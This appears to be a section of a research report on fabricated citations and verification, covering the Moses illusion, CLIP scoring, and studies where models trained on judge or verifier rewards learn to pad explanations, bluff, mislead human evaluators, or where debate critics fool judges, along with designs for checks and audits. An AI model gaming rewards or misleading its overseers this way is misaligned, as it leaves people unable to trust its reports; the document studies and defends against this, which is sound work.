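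Drawing attention to the exact difference between the right and wrong names worked better. In another of Kamas and colleagues' experiments, participants who first answered a question that stressed this difference missed 30% of the errors, while those who first answered an irrelevant question missed 42%.

Expertise reduces the illusion but doesn't remove it. The Conversation reports that even biology graduate students try to answer the question "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" The correct element is hydrogen, which is next to helium in the list of elements and is also a light gas.

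People who miss an error may still sense that something is wrong. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had participants answer questions, some of which contained a wrong name, first under time pressure while doing a second task and then again with no time limit. Those who missed the wrong name were less confident than they were about sound questions, even in the hurried first answer. Some people caught the error without needing time to think.

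### From trivia questions to peer review

None of these experiments involved peer reviewers or references, so applying them to reviewing is an inference. It is most plausible for wrong details that the reviewer could correct from memory, such as the names in the reference described earlier, which credited *Programming Is Hard* to three prominent researchers who didn't write it. A reviewer who knows the paper could miss this error much as someone who knows about Noah can miss the mention of Moses on the ark, because the false names are similarly plausible in context.

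The comparison with the trivia experiments is weaker for an invented finding. A reviewer who has never read the cited paper has no memory that contradicts the claim, so they can accept it out of ignorance, without any illusion, if it fits what they know about the subject. The rates from those experiments therefore don't measure how often reviewers miss such claims, and the true rate could be much higher.

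Reviewers can also open the cited paper, which the participants couldn't do. A reviewer who does so might still make a partial match between the claim and a passage on the same subject, but the experiments didn't test this. Most nonexistent references survive review, but that doesn't show that reviewers fall for an illusion, because the same thing would happen if they never looked at the reference list.

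Fabrications could be harder for reviewers to notice because they are rare. *Memory and the Moses illusion* found that people caught errors more often when errors were more common. Half of the questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments were faulty, whereas a reviewer may read hundreds of sound references before meeting a fabricated one.

### When a false detail raises the score

Some automated systems judge how well a text fits something by scoring their similarity. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image. They took a short, correct description, such as "a dog", and added one plausible but false detail, such as "on a skateboard", which should lower the score.

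Adding a false detail to a correct short description usually raised CLIP's score. On one set of photographs, CLIP scored the correct short description higher than the version with the false detail in only 34.0% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 40.2% when the false detail was an extra object and 27.8% when it was a relation between two objects. Results were similar with false details from a different language model (28.6%) and with a different collection of images (36.1%). The researchers checked the test examples by hand and removed any whose added detail was true or ambiguous.

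Kargi and colleagues trace the problem to CLIP's training, which matched whole captions to images and didn't require each part of a caption to be right. A caption that mentions roughly the right things can get a high score even if it gets the relation between them wrong. This is similar to partial matching in people. Length may also explain part of the effect, because the false description was always the longer one and CLIP learned from full captions.

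Kargi and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model on parts of captions. They split captions into objects and relations, wrote a slightly altered false version of each, and trained the model to score the true version higher. The new model preferred the correct short description to one with a false detail in 76.4% of cases, and in 79.2% when the false detail was a relation. It could still reward true details, and in 58.2% of cases it ranked a description with a true detail first, the short one second and the one with a false detail last.

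These results are for images and captions. Many text search tools also rank passages by similarity, and the same weakness could lead them to match a claim with a false detail more closely to its source than a vaguer but true claim. Kargi and colleagues didn't test this.

### Partial credit from language-model judges

Language models make related mistakes when they are given both a claim and the standard it has to meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 of these mistakes by having language models grade answers to medical and science questions against rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should contain. They counted a grade as wrong if three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all rejected it. GPT-5.4 then described why each mistake happened, and the researchers grouped the descriptions.

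| What the judge did | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement | 36.0% |
| Gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the exact point | 29.4% |

In all three kinds of mistake, the parts that fit make up for a part that doesn't. A judge that made the same kind of mistake when checking citations would accept a real paper on the right subject even if it didn't contain the finding cited.

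GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two judges, made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds. However, language models also sorted the mistakes by kind, and they may share some of the judges' weaknesses.

### Altered articles look more credible

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared false news articles that seven language models invented on a given topic with real articles that the models rewrote to be misleading. The rewritten articles are closer to mixed fabrications. Testing the models on 60 topics, with seven methods of getting them to comply, produced 5,880 attempts. GPT-5.2 scored the results on several scales, including how credible their sources looked and how much work the articles would take to verify.

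The rewritten articles' sources looked more credible than the invented articles' sources with six of the seven methods, because the rewritten articles kept real institutions and attributions. The invented articles scored higher for apparent verification effort, also with six of the seven. Averaged over the methods, rewritten articles scored 74 out of 100 for apparent source credibility and 51 for apparent effort, while invented articles scored 68 and 58.

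The judge saw only the text, so it rated how hard an article looked to check, and its lower effort score for rewritten articles doesn't mean they are easier to check. When a separate fact-checking agent searched the web, it found support for 82.7% of the claims in the articles rewritten by one method, only 13.6 percentage points less than in the originals. A reader who checked a few claims at random would probably find them all sound. Finding the altered one could require comparing the whole article with the original.

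The invented articles also mixed real and false details. Most of the real names were institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, and the invented ones were mostly people and contacts. A reader who confirmed that the institution exists would still not know whether its supposed expert does.

Fact-checking an article cost 17.86 US cents on average, about 12 times the 1.45 cents it cost to generate. The ratio ranged from under 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because the models' prices differ. Checking costs varied much less, from about 15 to 22 cents. These models wrote falsehoods on request, so the scores may not apply to errors that a model makes while trying to be accurate.

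### What training on these verdicts rewards

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers use its verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If a false claim gets the same score as a true one, the scores don't steer the model towards the true one. If a false detail raises the score, training makes the model more likely to produce details like it.

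A simple calculation shows when a false detail pays. Suppose a verifier gives *v* points for each specific detail in an answer, but deducts *c* points instead if it catches the detail being false. If the detail has a probability *q* of being false, and the verifier catches a share *d* of false details, adding it earns on average

*v*(1 − *qd*) − *cqd*.

This is positive when *qd* is less than *v*/(*v* + *c*). Suppose *v* and *c* are both one point. With a verifier that catches every false detail, adding a detail raises the expected score only if the detail is more likely to be true than false. With a verifier that catches 30% of false details, even a detail that is certainly false earns 0.4 points on average. An existence check catches no false details about real things, so *d* is zero and every added detail earns the full *v*. If the reward gives no points for detail, *v* is zero, and the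 check neither encourages nor discourages the error.

Training on people's verdicts can also make a model's errors harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback meant to reflect human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. People accepted wrong answers from the trained models more often than before, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems, though the models had got no better at the tasks. On the reading questions, the trained models sometimes made up evidence for a wrong answer. The models in the study are now old.

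### An experiment with a known right answer

A verifier's errors are usually hard to measure because there is no perfect verifier to compare it with. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that has a perfect verifier. A small program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and any earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which ones determined each decision. The model has to explain the decision by citing those features.

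Every feature the model can cite is real, so a wrong explanation has the form of a mixed fabrication. It names a real feature but falsely presents it as a reason for the decision. The true score combines the share of the cited features that mattered with the share of the needed features that the model cited.

One of the imperfect verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It couldn't detect padding, because a sufficient list stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added. For example, if three features matter and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, this verifier gives full marks. But only 3/8 of the cited features are relevant, so the true score is 0.55.

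The model learned to pad its explanations with more cited features. The number rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. In the first run, the model's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 over 150 training steps, while the verifier's score was 0.940. In the second, the true score fell to 0.639. The explanations got slightly shorter, so a reader watching for long answers wouldn't have noticed the padding.

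| What the verifier used in training did | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Scored the reasons exactly | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checked only that the cited features were sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checked only that no needed feature was missing | 0.692 |
| Checked only the decision word, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
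| Misread each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Used rules with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Treated some similar features as the same | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Had a language model identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The model already got the decision word right, so the verifier that checked only that word gave nearly every answer full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Its explanations stayed about as inaccurate as before. In a later run on another system, though, a model trained this way ended 0.094 below one trained on the exact score, while its verifier still reported near-perfect results.

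### Imperfect verifiers that did little harm

Several faulty verifiers in the same experiment worked almost as well as the exact one. When the verifier lacked one rule, or relied on a language model to identify the cited features, the final scores were within the range of the two runs that used the exact verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that training depends mainly on which of several answers scores higher. A verifier can give every answer the wrong score and still be useful if it ranks them correctly.

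The sufficiency check misranked explanations in about a fifth of comparisons, because it scored padded explanations at least as high as precise ones. The check of the decision word did no better than chance. The verifier that grouped similar features was wrong only 3% of the time. An imperfect verifier is therefore most dangerous when it consistently overrates something the model can easily do more of, such as padding.

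The harm was also smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment. In the original runs, models trained on the sufficiency check ended 0.218 below those trained on the exact score. In ten runs with different software, models and settings, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096. It was always in the same direction, and in seven runs it was more than two standard errors. The researchers tested several explanations, but none accounted for the smaller effect. All the models had about four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones.

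### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the verdicts of the two judges described above. At each stage, they took the rubric items for which the model had just started to earn credit and counted how many of those credits all three stronger models rejected.

With the weaker judge, the share of wrong new credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The scores it gave kept rising, while those from the stronger models levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow, so a better judge seems to prevent much of the damage.

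The stronger judge didn't prevent the whole problem, because the rubrics were also at fault. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% were for avoiding errors and other unwanted content. On the medical questions, even the model trained with the stronger judge gave more complete answers, but their factual correctness fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

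The trained answers were longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, as the calculation above predicts when training rewards detail and rarely penalizes mistakes. But the link is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up once. They suggest changing the balance of the rubric to test whether that balance causes the decline.

### When honesty pays more than bluffing

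Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards for answers that nobody can check. In one task, a model classifies a piece of code as "correct" or "buggy". A "buggy" answer must include an input that makes the code fail, which a program can test. The model gets *b* points for answering "correct", without any test, and *r* points for answering "buggy" with a valid input.

On buggy code, the false answer always gets a reward of *b*. If the model finds a valid input with probability *p*, the honest answer gets *pr* on average. One of the models succeeded 73.5% of the time, so if *r* and *b* were equal, it would get more reward by calling everything correct. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would stay honest when *pr* is greater than *b*. No run above that threshold ended with the model bluffing on most items. Most runs well below it ended that way, but some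 just below it recovered because training made the model better at finding valid inputs.

Rewarding the honest answer too heavily caused the opposite error. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

A model that bluffs may still have the right answer internally. In a related logic task, the researchers used a simple program to read the right answer from the model's internal activity, and the program still worked after training had taught the model to give the false answer. At least in that task, the reward had changed the model's answers more than its ability to work out the right one.

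### Rewards for real citations

None of these studies trained a model against a check of whether its citations exist, so we can only infer how such a check would affect mixed fabrications. The effect probably depends on how the reward counts citations.

A reward that gives one point if every citation is real would resemble the check of the decision word. It would discourage invented papers at first, but once the model reliably cited real ones, every answer would get the same score and the reward would no longer affect what the model says about them. A reward that gives a point for each real citation would be more like the sufficiency check. The model could score higher by adding real papers that don't support its claims, just as the model in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment added real features that hadn't affected the decision.

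## How to design checks that catch them

A practical procedure is to run the quick checks on every claim, then compare the claims that pass with the contents of their sources, which takes longer.

### Checking one report in five steps

Suppose an AI agent writes a short report for a company that wants a model to answer factual questions. The report recommends GPT-4o as more dependable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cites a source for each of four claims:

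- Most companies test a chatbot before they buy it. The cited study doesn't exist.
- Models can improve their answers by revising them. The link opens the Self-Refine paper, but the author list is made up.
- SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The reference is correct, but the claim is false.
- GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9%. The reference and both figures are correct.

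The checker starts by finding the work that each reference names. It should search for the title as well as the identifier, because a working identifier can lead to a different paper. It should also ignore index entries that come only from other papers' reference lists. This step removes the invented study. The checker should label a failed connection differently from a failed search. Fan and colleagues instruct their judge to record a blocked or broken page as a technical problem, not a hallucination.

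Next, the checker compares every field of the reference with the record of the work, which exposes the false author names in the Self-Refine reference. The checker should report which field failed, so that a person can quickly tell a mistyped page number from an invented author list.

In the third step, the agent must quote the exact passage each claim relies on and give its location. A program can then expose invented quotations by searching the source for those words. For the claim about time-sensitive knowledge, the agent might find no passage and drop the claim, or it might quote the paper's words about new television seasons out of context, as in the earlier example. The program should therefore also show the sentences around each passage. Some true claims have no passage to quote. For example, "the study did not control for age" describes an omission, so a checker has to read the whole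 paper.

*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule to train models that check claims. For a correct verdict of "support" or "refute", a model got full marks if it also found every piece of evidence in the answer key, half marks if it found more than half of the evidence, and no marks otherwise. A model therefore couldn't do well by confirming one part of a claim and guessing the rest.

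The fourth step is to judge the claim and the passage together, with the full text available. The agent chose the passage, so the judge also has to look for passages that contradict it. In the SimpleQA paper, that means finding the rule that answers must not change over time. Kekatos and colleagues recommend attaching a "warrant" to each verdict, a separate record that someone else can check. It would identify the document that settled the question, state what would change the verdict, and show whether the same claim in different words would get the same verdict.

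Finally, the judge tests the report's conclusion. Both SimpleQA scores are correct, but they don't justify the recommendation because they leave out GPT-4o's much higher rate of wrong answers. A judge can always look for another omission, so one practical limit is to list the claims the conclusion depends on, and test only those and the links between them.

| Step | What it removes from the example | Approximate cost |
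|---|---|---|
| Resolve the reference | the invented study | 0.14 seconds per reference |
| Compare all fields | the Self-Refine reference | 9 seconds per reference |
| Match the passage | nothing, unless the agent invents a quotation | very little once the checker has the text |
| Judge claim and passage | "time-sensitive knowledge" | 10 seconds for a tool, 5 minutes for a person |
| Test the conclusion | the recommendation of GPT-4o | unknown, but rises with the number of claims |

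The times come from the different tools and annotators described earlier, so they are only a rough guide. For claims about software, running the code can often replace the fourth step.

### The accuracy and cost of an automated judge

The HALLUHARD judge carries out most of the first, second and fourth steps. For each claim, a language model writes a search query and receives five candidate sources. It opens up to two web pages and one PDF, then checks whether it has enough evidence. It can repeat this up to five times, and if it still doesn't have enough, a second model with its own web search takes over.

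Fan and colleagues compared this judge and two others with their two human annotators on about 120 claims about research papers.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD judge with both | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with both | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with both | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Fan and colleagues compared the judge with the annotators' consensus, which may be easier to match than one person's verdicts, so its 97.0% doesn't mean that it checks references better than a person. On content, the judge did worse than the people. With only 120 claims, the 87.9% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so its lead over the OpenAI model could be chance.

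On 100 legal claims, an annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content. Those figures may be a little high because the annotator reviewed the judge's decisions instead of assessing the claims independently.

The judge is sometimes too strict. It rejected a sound paraphrase of a 2006 book by Dweck because the paraphrase included sample questions that weren't in the book. It also failed a reference to a real US appeal decision because its search results didn't confirm the page number. At other times the judge is too lenient. It accepted a mixed fabrication that attributed a general rule about puns in trademarks to the *Zatarain's* case about the name "Fish-Fri". The check had access to the full text of the judgment, where the annotator found no such rule.

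Judging ten answers cost about $0.11 in search fees, or roughly a tenth of a cent per claim, plus the cost of running GPT-5-mini. The total was about a third of the OpenAI model's cost. The two annotators needed around ten hours for the same ten answers, partly because they had to understand the papers first.

The judge must extract claims before it can check them. It extracted 128 from the ten answers, including every claim the annotators had found and three that both had overlooked. However, it extracts only claims with citations. A checker that works this way needs a separate rule for uncited statements, or a model could avoid the check by leaving out its citations.

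### Random deep checks

A person can check a random sample of the claims that pass the automatic steps. If a share *p* of those claims is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In HALLUHARD, about 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a sound reference were unsupported. At that rate, checking ten claims gives a 94% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. If only 1% of claims are unsupported, that chance falls below 10%, and a 95% chance requires checking 299 claims. At five minutes a claim, checking ten takes 50 minutes and checking 299 takes about 25 hours.

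The formula assumes that each deep check is perfect. If a check catches only a share *d* of false claims, *pd* replaces *p*. If 24% of claims are false and a check catches 88% of them, ten checks have a 91% chance of finding at least one.

The sample has to be random because mixed fabrications tend to look sound, so a reader who checks only suspicious claims will miss most of them. A writer who can predict which claims will get a deep check could also take care with those and neglect the others.

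A text can contain many false claims even if a small sample of them has no errors. If ten randomly chosen claims all turn out to be true, up to 26% of all the claims could still be false, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to below 5% takes 59 randomly chosen claims, all of them true.

Estimating how many claims are false is a different task from catching them all. If 24 of a report's 100 claims are false, ten random checks will find two or three of them on average and miss more than 20. The sample gives the reader reason to distrust the report, but it doesn't show which of the other claims are wrong. Catching every error requires checking every claim with a method that never misses a false one.

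When there are many claims, estimating the share that are false takes far less work than checking every one. About 280 random checks can estimate a rate near 24% to within five percentage points, whether the model has written ten thousand claims or a million. That is enough to compare two models or to decide whether a model's reports need full checking. It isn't enough for a legal brief, where one false claim about a case can lead to a penalty.

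Errors also tend to cluster in particular documents, as İlter found in the 50 survey papers. Checking a few claims in each of many reports therefore gives a better estimate of the overall error rate than checking many claims in a few. If a sampled claim is false, the rest of that report is worth checking in full.

### When a deep check is worth its cost

Checking 1,000 claims by hand at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, which is too much for most purposes. But a person doesn't have to give every claim the same attention. A check is worth making if its cost is less than

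*p* × *d* × *L*,

where *L* is the loss that the false claim would cause. Suppose the checker earns $30 an hour, so that each check costs $2.50, and catches every error. If 24% of claims are false, it is worth checking any claim whose falsehood would cost more than about $10. If only 1% are false, the threshold rises to $250.

These losses are hard to estimate, but the formula shows what to check first. In the example report, the recommendation depends on the two SimpleQA scores and hardly at all on the claim about companies testing chatbots, so a checker with ten minutes should spend that time on the scores and what the scores leave out.

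### False alarms and shared mistakes

A model judge can reduce human work by selecting the claims a person should read. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 claims are false and that the judge correctly classifies 88% of the false claims and 88% of the sound ones. Fan and colleagues don't report those two rates separately, so using the same rate for both is an assumption. The judge would flag 211 false claims and 91 sound ones, and a person could review all 302 in about 25 hours. Of the 698 claims that passed, 29 would be false, or about 4%, compared with 24% at the start.

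The same judge would be much less useful for a more accurate writer. If only ten of the 1,000 claims were false, it would flag about nine of them along with 119 sound claims, so 93% of its warnings would be wrong. As with the reference checkers described earlier, people who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

The judge can send a claim to a person instead of rejecting it, and show the passage behind each warning so that the person can quickly dismiss a mistaken one. It can also separate contradictions from claims that go slightly beyond the source, since disagreements about how strictly to read a source caused many of the HALLUHARD judge's errors. Operators should test any judge on claims from the writer it will check before they use it, because the share of its warnings that are correct depends on how often that writer is wrong.

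The judge may also share the writer's mistakes. If both models learned the same false association, the judge may accept the false claim. A second judge helps only if it catches false claims that the first misses. Two judges that each miss 12% of false claims would together miss about 1.4% if their errors were independent, but still 12% if they missed the same ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak and a strong judge made nearly the same mix of mistakes, which suggests that judges' errors are unlikely to be independent.

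The HALLUHARD judge runs on GPT-5-mini, yet it rated GPT-5.2 with search below Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions. It therefore doesn't obviously favour models from its own family, but it could still make the same mistakes they do.

Text searches, calculations and test runs can reduce the problem because they don't depend on a model's judgment of what is plausible. People should also check a random sample of the claims that the judge accepted, since the judge won't flag mistakes it shares with the writer.

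### Audits during training

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning in which an imperfect automatic check supplies the reward. They prove that, without other information about correctness, even a complete record of the training can't reveal the errors that the check accepts.

The argument compares a situation in which every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. A program that reads only this record can't tell the two situations apart. It also can't be guaranteed to reduce the accepted errors without losing correct answers, because it can't identify which answers are wrong.

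If developers used an existence check as the reward, they could tell from the record that more citations led to real papers, but not whether those papers supported the claims.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. Their method uses the errors found to make similar errors less likely, and adjusts this correction so that it doesn't slow the overall growth in accepted answers. Correct answers therefore make up for any reduction in wrong ones. In a simpler simulation, a correction without this adjustment at first made correct answers rarer too.

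They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
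| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, almost all of them wrong. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers repaired nearly all the damage.

That result may depend on the task being simple. The prompts encouraged one error, copying the hint, so a few examples could teach the model to avoid it. False claims about real papers vary more, so auditing one may do less to prevent others. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that the audits cover every kind of accepted error the model produces.

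Auditing a quarter of answers would be time-consuming for citations. If training produced 100,000 accepted claims, a person would need more than 2,000 hours to audit a quarter of them at five minutes each. Developers would probably use a stronger model as the auditor, but it would also make mistakes, and Moya and colleagues warn that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction.

### Debate with verified quotations

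In AI debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that each model will expose the other's errors, so the judge can reach the right answer even if they couldn't have found it alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debaters could mark words as a quotation, and a program compared them with the story. If they matched exactly, the judge saw the quotation marked as verified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

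| Judge's information | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and possible answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The model judge was less accurate when debaters argued without the quotation tool, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it was given quotations without any arguments.

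But the tool proves only that the words are in the story, not that they support the answer. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose wrongly. In the sessions with one adviser, the most common cause was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer, which happened in 74% of the errors. These advisers often quoted real passages that seemed to fit their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. The judges asked for contrary evidence but couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or there was none.

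In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, but it has to find it first. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Asking the model judge several times can correct a careless reading, but it can't add evidence that the judge never saw. Taking the majority verdict from repeated attempts raised the judge's accuracy after debates by about four percentage points but didn't help with a single adviser.

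This suggests checking citations by giving a second model the whole source and asking it to quote the passage that most weakens the claim. The judge should also read the source when it can, because in the same experiment a model judge with the full story was right 92.5% of the time, much more often than with debate. Debate is more useful when the sources are too long or too technical for the judge.

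These models are now old, and the debaters differed from the judge only in having access to the story. The question for today's models is whether debate still works when the debaters are more capable than the judge and training rewards them for winning.

### Recent results on training models to debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve difficult mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't see the correct answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a second copy of the model criticized the solution first, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell.

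Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the training used the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap.

The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training at the right moment. Kenton and colleagues also found that an even weaker judge was easier to fool, but that letting the solver reply to the critic offset this.

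The critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early runs, it wrote ever longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting its objections to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but sometimes left too little space for a useful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits.

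Other results from 2026 are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment, the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with false objections. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that optimizing the critic brought little further improvement.

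None of these experiments involved citations. In a citation check, a critic could raise a false objection to a sound claim, which would itself mix real and false details. The checker should therefore require an exact passage from the source to support each of the critic's statements about it, just as it does for the writer's.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate has a more basic problem when an argument is long. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an "obfuscated argument" and had no solution for it.

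The problem arises because debates often break a question into parts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument made of steps a person can judge may be far too long to write out, so the debaters explore only one path through it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a software example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value, then that a library function inside it behaves differently, and finally that the installed version doesn't match the documentation. The judge has to settle only the last claim, which takes a moment.

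This works if the critic knows where the error is. But suppose a report supports its conclusion with 200 technical claims. The critic may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but not which claim is wrong. The claim it challenges will probably be sound, and the judge will then side with the report. Random checks have the same problem, since checking ten claims would find a single false one among 200 only 5% of the time.

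Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, called prover-estimator debate:

1. The prover splits the main claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim alone.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because it can give low probabilities to claims it can't confirm. The prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If neither side can locate the error, the estimator wins and the judge doesn't accept the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation.

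Some correct arguments fail too. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 independent claims to be true. If each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has an 82% chance. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 36%. That argument is unstable, because an estimator could hardly justify choosing 99% over 95% for a claim about what a paper means. An argument would be much more stable if several sources each supported its conclusion separately.

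In July 2026, a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem, caused by the original definition of stability. The result is mathematical, so it doesn't show how well models would follow these rules after training. It does suggest that, by default, if a report's conclusion depends on a long chain of claims that nobody can check, readers shouldn't accept it merely because nobody has found a mistake.

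### Claims that a program can recompute

For some claims, a program can work out the right answer and compare it with the text. US companies file their accounts with machine-readable labels in a format called XBRL, which records what each figure measures, the period it covers and its unit. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, describe a checker that uses these labels:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes the figures and the formula needed to answer it.
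2. A program looks up each figure, and accepts it only if the concept, the period and the unit all match.
3. The program confirms the formula from the question, the company's own filing or a list of standard definitions.
4. A solver, which tests whether a set of equations can all be true together, compares the result with the answer and allows for rounding.

One question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. The filing lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, which add up to $62,151 million. Suppose a model answered $57,467 million, which is Apple's total for 2024. Searching the filing for that number would not expose the error, because the 2024 total appears there too. Adding the two 2025 expenses would show that the answer is wrong.

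Hall and colleagues' main test has 600 questions, and Qwen3-30B, an open model, got 232 wrong. A language-model judge accepted 87 of the wrong answers, and VeriFin accepted none. VeriFin also accepted more of the correct answers, 304 to the judge's 166. In the comparison mentioned earlier, 92 of the 600 answers were wrong, and VeriFin again accepted none.

The advantage was much smaller when a stronger model, GPT-5.5, answered the same 600 questions. The judge accepted only one wrong answer. But on a second set of 403 questions from financial reports, the judge accepted 31 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers, while VeriFin accepted none.

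The main test suits VeriFin unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same calculation links that the checker reads. They also added 19 definitions to VeriFin's list specifically for another test, FinanceBench. VeriFin rejected 63 of Qwen's correct answers. In some of these cases, it misread the quantity or chose the wrong period, such as by checking a correct 2025 answer against 2026 figures. The solver's arithmetic is reliable, but a language model helps choose what to calculate.

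VeriFin gives no verdict if it can't confirm the figures or the formula. On FinanceBench, it gave a verdict on 49% to 82% of questions, depending on which model had answered them. Filed data has gaps too. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking financial statements, started with 50 companies but dropped seven because their filings used non-standard labels or lacked key figures.

This approach works only for claims that follow from structured records by a known rule. A program could check a company's revenue growth this way, but not a claim that new management caused it.

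### Sources that the checker cannot read

RefVerifier's results showed that many claims cite a source the checker can't open. Marking them all as false would reject many sound claims, but passing them would let a writer avoid the check by citing papers behind a paywall.

The checker should put claims whose sources it can't read in a separate group and report how large that group is. Suppose it can read the sources for 60% of a report's claims and finds that 10% of those claims are false. Between 6% and 46% of all the report's claims could then be false, depending on how many of the unchecked claims are true. Reporting only the 10% would hide this uncertainty. The unchecked claims may well be false more often than the checked ones, because the writer may also have been unable to open their sources and guessed what they said.

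Models may need training to use a verdict such as "not enough info". He and colleagues found that larger models were overconfident and tended to avoid it. A fixed rule that the checker can't return "supported" unless it has obtained the text is safer.

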